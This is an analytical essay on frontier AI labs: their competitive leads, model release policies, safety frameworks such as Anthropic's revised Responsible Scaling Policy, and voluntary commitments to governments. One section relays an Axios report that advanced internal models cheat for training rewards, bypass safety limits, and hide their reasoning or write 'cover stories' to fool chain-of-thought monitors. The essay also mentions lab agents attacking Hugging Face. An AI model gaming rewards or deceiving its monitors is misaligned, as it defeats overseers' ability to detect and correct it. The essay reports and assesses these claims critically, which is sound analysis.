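CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. The plan depends on that lead, because a careful lab makes the outcome safer only if it is far enough ahead to stop and check. In early 2026 Amodei spoke of a lead of several months, but Anthropic may have used up much of it on the Mythos delay. If the lead is now a few weeks, Anthropic would have little time to act on its good intentions before a rival caught up.

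The defence also assumes that the lab will stay careful, which is uncertain too. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Thezvi points out that he doesn't explain how the company would discover this, or why it would then stop. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a former employee told The Washington Post that many staff think it is responsible for the company to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. People who think this way would find it very hard to recognise when they should give up their lead.

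### Did a careful lab speed up the race?

In the worked example, suppose each extra year of safety research would remove 4 points of risk. Superintelligence arriving a year early would then add 4 points, so the careful lab's 3-point benefit would offset a speed-up of nine months, or about thirteen months if rivals also copied its precautions. These numbers are invented, but anyone defending a lab's entry has to estimate how much sooner superintelligence will arrive because the company exists.

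OpenAI, whose founders wanted a counterweight to Google, clearly sped up Google's work on chatbots, probably by quite a lot, though Google would have built them eventually. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, according to The New York Times. Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". By April 2023 Google had merged its two main AI laboratories to move faster.

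Anthropic's early record is better, since it held Claude back until after ChatGPT's release. When it claimed to have the strongest model in March 2024, people disagreed about the effect on the race. In the online discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one reader argued that slightly better scores on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, could hardly speed it up. Another replied that what competitors believe about a rival's model can matter more than how good it is. By 2026 Anthropic's lead was large enough that giving it up would have mattered, so the company was probably adding more pressure than it had three years earlier.

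General trends in AI progress can't isolate Anthropic's effect, because nobody can observe the same years without the company. Documents from inside rival labs would help much more. If OpenAI or Google brought forward a training run or raised its budget because of a Claude release, somebody probably wrote that down. Musk's lawsuit made Altman's 2015 email public, so a court case could in principle do the same for these records.

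Anthropic's orders for computing power are also evidence of how much it has sped up the race. If its $500 billion of deals used up chips that other labs would have bought, much of its growth replaced theirs and the race as a whole sped up less. If suppliers responded to the orders by building factories and data centres they wouldn't have built otherwise, Anthropic added to the total supply of computing power. The suppliers should know which is closer to the truth.

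Anthropic could also survey its roughly 5,300 employees about where they would be working if it didn't exist. Engineers who would have gone to OpenAI add little to the speed of the race, but those who joined only because Anthropic seemed responsible, and would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, add much more. Several of the founders would also have to account for their earlier work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, because that model did much to start the race they later said they had to join.

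## How widely and how soon to release powerful models

OpenAI and Meta present their release policies as an answer to the charge of irresponsibility. OpenAI says society adapts best if it encounters stronger AI gradually. Meta says wide access spreads the benefits, exposes flaws and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands.

### Learning in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first and then released the rest over the next nine months. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think the delay was particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work. But she thought it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later offered GPT-3 through an API, which let outside programs use the model while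 it stayed on the company's computers. It then launched ChatGPT to the public.

OpenAI came to call this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing stronger models in steps so that developers and society can learn from each one. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that people understand a technology better once they have used it, and that a gradual transition gives governments time to write rules. He also argued that the lab can learn how people misuse a model while the model is still weak enough for mistakes to be small.

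Releasing weaker models early has taught people some lessons before more powerful ones arrive. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The story made the risk widely known among lawyers, though many have repeated the mistake since. If lawyers had first met AI as a system that ran whole cases by itself, learning the same lesson would have done their clients far more harm.

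Iterative deployment works less well for dangers that appear only at a higher level of ability. For example, a lab can't learn how to contain a model that is skilled at hacking by observing one that can't hack. The method therefore depends on abilities growing smoothly enough that each model resembles the next. Shah and colleagues also assume this in DeepMind's safety plan.

The case for gradual release also depends on the time between steps, and critics can object that gradual release may still be fast development. Twelve small releases in a year bring society to the same place as one large release in December. Meta released five models between April and mid-October 2026, from the first Muse Spark through versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to the stronger Muse Wonder. California took a year to get from the vetoed SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53, and a legislature working at that speed would still have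 been studying the first Muse model when Meta released the fifth.

Releases can also shorten the time available, because they bring in money and alarm competitors, as ChatGPT alarmed Google. In his essay, Altman listed an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

### Meta promises to open general intelligence

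Meta adopted its policy of openness partly to catch up. In early 2023 the company reportedly felt left behind by ChatGPT, and LeCun proposed publishing its language model, LLaMA. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use it, but Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. Meta released LLaMA that February to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) where anyone could download them. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, told Meta in a letter that it had effectively put a powerful tool in the hands of "bad actors". Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

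On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg extended the policy to AI that didn't exist yet. KTVU's *Mark Zuckerberg plans to build advanced AI, worrying experts* (2024) reprints a post in which he wrote that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". Information Age reported that he said in a video that Meta should make the technology as widely available "as we responsibly can".

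Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, told The Guardian that the prospect was "really very scary". She said the technology could do great harm in the wrong hands and that it was "so irresponsible for a company to suggest it". She also thought AGI was many years away. According to Silicon UK's *Meta Criticised Over ‘Irresponsible’ AI Plans*, she took this as a reason to get regulation in place with some urgency, and called it a matter of public safety.

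David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory dismissed the "general intelligence" part of the plan as "just as vaporous as the 'metaverse'", the virtual world after which Zuckerberg had renamed his company. But Hall's objection applies even if AGI is far off, because Zuckerberg was committing Meta to a way of releasing it before anyone knew what it could do or what laws would govern it. The word "responsibly" in his promise allowed Meta to back out, but Meta would also decide when to do so.

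LeCun defended open research at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same week. He credited it with the field's fast progress, saying "it makes the entire field accelerate". He wasn't answering Hall, who wanted time to regulate and was unlikely to find faster progress reassuring.

That July, Zuckerberg wrote a fuller case for opening models. He argued that it would give more people the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and help society use the technology more evenly and safely. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, sets this argument beside his business reason. Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI to do the same. David Evan Harris, who once managed research on responsible AI at Meta, told GZERO Media that openness also gets "a lot of people to do free labor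 for Meta", because outsiders improve the model. These business benefits don't make Zuckerberg's argument about power wrong, but they do mean that Meta gave up little revenue by acting on it in 2024.

Mark Zuckerberg had already allowed for an exception, saying on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly. On 30 July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Hall could claim to have been partly right, since Zuckerberg now accepted that a company might build systems it shouldn't release to everyone.

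### What Meta opened in 2026

| 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Muse Spark | Closed, with a private preview for selected partners |
| August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open weights |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch; Meta wouldn't say whether it would open the weights |
| October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Through Meta's own services |
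| October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open weights |

Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark in April broke with its earlier practice, as Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* noted. In August Zuckerberg released Glimmer as an open-weight model and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 soon, according to Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026). Meta had distilled Glimmer from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta may also have returned to open releases to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

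Meta now gives away good models and sells access to its best. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the Wonder models as Meta's most capable to date and says they are available through an API and a coding tool. In November, Meta also made Muse Wonder available through an API on Google's cloud service, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud*.

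Safety is one reason to keep Wonder closed. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards, so Meta's lower estimate holds only while Meta controls the model.

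But Meta's commercial position has also changed. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta didn't rely on selling access to models. It now does sell access, so opening its best model would lose it customers. Meta therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to keep Wonder closed, and nobody outside the company can tell which decided the matter. Anyone may pay to use Wonder, so Zuckerberg could say that Meta isn't hoarding it. But customers can't inspect or modify the model, and Meta can cut them off, which is the dependence he warned about.

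Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company says that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Meta published detailed test results that day but said the full evaluation report would come later. It said the same about Wonder. If the reports reveal problems, Meta can still change Wonder, but not the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded.

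### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

Suppose a new model turns out to help thieves steal $10 million a month. If the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer notices the misuse after a month, the developer can block it and the loss stops at $10 million. If the thieves have their own copy, they can keep using it until something better replaces it. After two years they have taken $240 million. The developer is also less likely to notice, because it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

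Licences don't help much. Meta's terms for Llama 2 required very large companies to ask for a licence and users to disclose known dangers, but Harris pointed out that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement", which may deter Google but not a criminal gang. European law is stricter with the strongest open models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models. Even so, a regulator can punish Meta more easily than it can retrieve weights that have already been released.

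Defenders of open release can give a good answer to criticism of any particular model by asking what it adds to what people can already get. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin", but it trails the best Chinese ones. Without it and another new American model, Lambert writes, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would beat the best Western one. A criminal who downloads Muse Spark Open therefore gains little. Like other versions of the replaceability defence, this argument excuses a company that follows others, but not the first to open a model with a new and dangerous ability. If each company then matches the last and goes slightly further, none of them has to justify the total increase in risk.

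Open weights also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because closed models restrict use for cybersecurity work, GDN Online reported. The American labs had imposed those restrictions to stop attackers, but in this case the restrictions hindered a company defending itself against a closed lab's own unreleased AI.

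The case shows what LeCun's warning about centralised control means in practice. If a few firms hold the best tools and decide who may use them and for what, everyone else depends on those firms' judgment, even in an emergency. A model on your own computer still works if its developer changes its terms, goes bankrupt or comes under government pressure.

How far open weights spread power is less clear. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open fills 816 gigabytes, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which a small business could afford. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running the model for many users at once takes much more computing power and expertise. Training a successor takes billions of dollars. People who download the model can use today's AI more independently, but Meta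 and a few others still decide what to build next and which models to open.

### Restricted release

Between opening a model to everyone and locking it away, the labs used several intermediate arrangements in 2026.

| Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can do about a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone with strong enough computers | Muse Spark Open | Publish a corrected version, while old copies remain |
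| Any customer, without the most dangerous abilities | GPT-6 Astra | Change or withdraw the model, or ban a user |
| Chosen partners | Claude Mythos before June | The same, with far fewer users to watch |
| The lab's own staff and AI agents | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Stop using it |

Anthropic's delay of Mythos gave selected partners a head start on attackers. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts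 customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI held back one set of abilities, whereas Anthropic had kept a whole model from most customers. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users more, but its safeguards have to withstand everyone who tries to get around them.

Restricted release is a reasonable compromise when defenders can use the time before general release. A software company that can repair its product in a month gains a lot from a four-month head start, but a hospital that needs six months to replace old equipment is still exposed for two months after the general release. A rival may also release a similar model sooner, which would shorten the head start for both.

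The open-source objection is stronger here than against ordinary closed models, because the lab chooses the partners. Large technology firms and banks are obvious candidates. A small charity with badly protected donor records is less likely to be invited, though it may need the help more. Having a government or an independent body choose the partners would partly answer the objection while keeping the delay before wider release.

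A lab can use a model heavily without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. In an August 2026 risk report, the company described the model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 for coding, agents' work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell. An unreleased model therefore isn't necessarily one the lab considers too dangerous, though by November the discussion had turned to danger.

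### What staff told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that researchers found difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

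Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that models get better at cheating as they become more capable. Labs improve them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and gets rewards for passing tests, and cheating for the reward can include bypassing safety limits. The second is that models can evade monitoring. Monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. But the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" that satisfies the monitors.

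Mills's report deserves some skepticism. "Many" is vague, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two companies that each employ thousands. Those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and some insiders told Mills that the problem is fixable. But the sources' account fits what the labs disclosed about their models this year, and neither company's spokesperson denied it in the quotes Mills gives. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

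Anthropic is right about that, and the point counts against its own industry. Hugging Face was the victim of models that OpenAI hadn't released. A model that can reach the internet, or write code that other systems will run, can harm outsiders before it has any customers. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Neera Tanden, a former Biden adviser, says companies shouldn't release technology that they can't control. A lab could fully follow that advice by keeping the model for itself, and the model could still harm outsiders. Representative Casar's response was more useful because he wants the worried employees, who know what happens before a release, to speak directly to the public.

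### Adapting to models the public never meets

Iterative deployment only works if the public model is close to the strongest one. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every *T* months, and the public uses models that are *L* months behind. The best internal model can then handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, the gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones is a factor of 2. If AI research by AI cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lag makes it a factor of 8. The lab could keep to its six-month schedule throughout and truthfully say that it had changed nothing, while the public knew less and less about what the lab was using.

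Computing power widens the gap further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes one research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens (pieces of words) in about 36 hours. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses the whole allowance gets about 3 million in the same time. The run therefore produced about ten times as many tokens, from a model that nobody outside the lab can buy. Parekh concludes that researchers' view of AI's risks differs from the public's partly because the AI they work with is different. That would explain why a warning from inside a lab can sound exaggerated to someone whose chatbot has just made a simple counting mistake.

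People still learn a good deal from public releases about fraud, cheating at school and the jobs that today's AI changes. They learn much less about how to control a system that hides its reasoning, because the people who could learn from such a system never see it.

Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the labs and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI already does something like this when it publishes proofs from an unreleased model. Patients would get new drugs and mathematicians would get new theorems, without terrorists getting the model. But the labs would decide which diseases and theorems to work on, and could use the models to strengthen their own position. LeCun's worry about capture would then apply to scientific discovery as well as to information. Even Meta's policy of opening slightly weaker models wouldn't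 help much if the gap between those and the strongest models kept growing.

A lab that keeps its best model for internal use could still report what the model can do and how the company uses it, and let outside evaluators test it before staff rely on it. Anthropic's account of Model 2 is a modest example. Disclosure like this would give governments some of the warning that Altman promised in 2023. But it wouldn't show what happens when millions of people try a model in ways no evaluator imagined, which was the main attraction of releasing models in steps.

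The time before release could also serve as the brief pause that Bostrom recommends between building AGI and fully deploying it, but only if the lab spends that time learning to control the model. If the lab instead has the model build a stronger successor, development continues at full speed while the public waits.

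## Whether the labs keep their safety promises

When a lab has not released its strongest model, outsiders depend on safety rules that the lab wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published such rules and made promises to governments. Their record is better evidence than their arguments of whether they break their word.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability in five steps:

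1. The lab names an ability that could do severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold. The lowest one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
3. It tests new models. The testers have to try hard to draw the ability out, because a model that fails a lazy test may still succeed for a determined user.
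4. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab adds safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers, and security to stop thieves from copying the weights, since a thief could remove the filters.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab holds the model back or, at the most dangerous levels, stops developing it.

Without the last step, a framework only describes what the lab hopes to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

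Testing has turned out to be harder than the labs expected. Anthropic (2026) admits in its explanation of the policy's third version that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model may know virology and still be unable to guide a novice through a failed experiment. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends. A lab therefore often has to rely on judgement, without knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

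### Who decides, and who checks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers, in certain cases | Outside testers and a committee of the board | Outside parties, where the company considers it appropriate or has to involve them |
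| Can rivals' conduct loosen the rules? | Yes | Yes | Less explicitly |

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models already pose the same risk. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument especially tempting.

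Anthropic's rule requires a full outside review only if the company's report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. In a separate yearly audit, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

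OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommends removing that power. At Google DeepMind, the governance body must approve a documented argument for a model's safety before the model can go into broad use, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. But FLI couldn't tell which body there could halt a release against executives' wishes. A review of the latest version of the company's safety framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also calls the new governance section thin.

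OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. Before that, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model with adequate safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The clause applies only if the rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and The Decoder notes that any change mustn't raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change publicly.

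Those conditions are reasonable for a single decision. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether they hold, and a second lab could then cite OpenAI's release to justify its own. Google DeepMind has no equally direct clause, though it acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. FLI reported finding no mechanism for auditing Meta's, and no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

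### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first of the labs' safety frameworks and the strictest on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The company met the first serious test of that policy. In May 2025 it turned on stronger safeguards for its most capable models, mainly filters against biological and chemical weapons, though it was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold. It has since improved the filters.

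The rules also became easier to meet. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, because it thought the old deadline had encouraged rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, when the stronger security standard first applied, it exempted itself from defending model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get past the filters.

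Each change has a plausible reason, and being three days late posed little danger. But two of the changes relaxed rules shortly before those rules would have mattered.

The next policy change came at a more awkward time. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

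### What version 3.0 removed and added

Under the new RSP, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other companies do. Earlier versions were never completely binding, since Anthropic could revise them and had warned that it might relax the rules if rivals didn't follow similar ones. The current version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. It doesn't promise to adopt the stricter ones on its own.

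It also added new duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, so any of them could object if the public version hid bad news. thezvi notes that METR questioned one report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress. In October it met one of these goals nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company describes the items on the roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments.

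Part of the promise to pause remains in an appendix. It applies only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| No rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
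| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Critics most fear the last situation, which is also when the leader in the race model cuts its precautions. The first row applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that it is ahead, and labs rarely have such evidence about what their rivals are about to finish.

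### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, the American government had turned against regulation, and no single company could meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. As an example of the third, it cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to withstand the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible".

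The argument from ambiguity is the weakest. If a lab can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it has a reason to treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2025.

If the safeguards are impossible, that is a reason to rewrite the list of safeguards, but it doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 for exactly this case, in which it needed protection it couldn't provide. A company can always stop training a model. Anthropic's real objection is the replaceability defence again, that stopping alone would be costly and might not help, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

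The political reason may not last. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills that would give a new regulator the power to block dangerous models, and that none of them overrides stronger state laws. If one passes, Anthropic could restore a firm commitment to stop without fearing that its American competitors would carry on.

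Anthropic's critics see the change as a retreat. FLI's reviewers called it a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse it. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause, which would have been the hardest of the labs' voluntary commitments to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

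### A threshold that is hard to cross

Much of the RSP applies only to models that can automate AI research, so the exact definition matters. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and further acceleration is likely.

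"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these make effective computing power grow by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9.

Two years in a row of ninefold growth give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would require about 81-fold growth in a single year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping overall progress from slowing. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to a factor of 3 a year, but AI systems doing research keep it at 9. The model wouldn't cross the threshold, even though AI would be responsible for half of the year's progress, measured in the same way. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect it.

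This definition of a runaway process is coherent, but it is a poor measure of how much people depend on AI systems they can't check, because a lab could hand most of its research to AI while progress stayed at the usual rate. The RSP has a separate, weaker entry for models that could sabotage a lab's work. There, Anthropic promises to report on the danger but not to pause.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which the Swedish site labels as AI-written, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP just before it sold shares to the public. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the rules in the appendix now apply, and any heavily redacted risk report on a model that reaches it needs outside review.

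### Safety-washing and honest revision

Safety-washing means talking about safety to gain trust without changing conduct to match. A policy change alone doesn't prove safety-washing, since rules written for the chatbots of 2023 may be a poor fit for today's agents.

Suppose Thimble, the invented company with the birdsong app, promised to delete recordings within 30 days and then found that its backup system took 45. If it tells its users, explains the problem and deletes everything by day 45, it has revised its promise honestly. If it changes "we delete" to "we aim to delete" deep in its terms while its adverts still promise privacy, it is safety-washing.

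An honest company that loosens a safety promise announces what it has dropped, keeps a rule that still forbids something it might want to do, and would tighten the rule again if the reason for loosening it went away. Safety-washing means dropping the promise while still benefiting from the reputation it earned.

Anthropic does fairly well by these standards. It announced the rewrite, gave its reasons and keeps the old versions online. Its filters and delayed releases are real changes in conduct. The new policy forbids some things, but mostly in circumstances that Anthropic may never face. For two and a half years, Anthropic also got credit for a pause promise that many people took to be firmer than it was. That isn't the same as page nine of Thimble's terms, but a company with Anthropic's reputation should have corrected the impression sooner.

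OpenAI also announced its 2025 changes openly, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). One change removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it prepared for regulators, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks as that document, which suggests that regulators led OpenAI to restore a topic it had dropped voluntarily.

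### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring sheet to grade all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

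These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights superbly but told nobody would get zero. Companies have good reasons to keep their defenses secret from attackers. Still, outsiders can't put much trust in a promise they can't check. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, by its own count, has now found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that secrecy wasn't the only problem. Amodei thinks that number is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If so, other labs' weights were also less safe than their 2023 promises implied.

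The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR's list of frameworks includes ten of the sixteen. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) are not on it, and FLI was still urging both to publish a framework in July 2026.

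The second Seoul promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current RSP, which allows the company to proceed with a model that poses a high absolute risk if rivals' models are similarly dangerous. Anthropic could answer that Seoul left each company to choose its own limits. That is true, but it means the promise did not restrain any company willing to change its limits.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, a promise that Fortune's sources said it never kept. No later government commitment includes a number like this, so they are all harder to break.

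### Two late safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and offered it free to all users within a week. On 16 April, 22 days after the launch, it published a short report on the model's testing, and it added more detail later. In August, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt frontier development, organised the letter.

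Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. It had earlier said that the March version was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full release. That distinction makes sense for a test with a few hundred users, but much less for a product open to anyone with a Google account, because the public faced whatever risks the model had from the first day.

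xAI did worse. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report, the day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Both worked for competitors, though Marks conceded that the other labs' practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the company hadn't published the results. It published a report on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Its final safety framework appeared that month as well, about three months after a deadline xAI had set itself.

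The critics' own employers had lapses too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. All of these companies had promised openness about significant models, but each decided for itself which models were significant and when the report was due.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI publishes the best-known comparison of the labs. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and FLI averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

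| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
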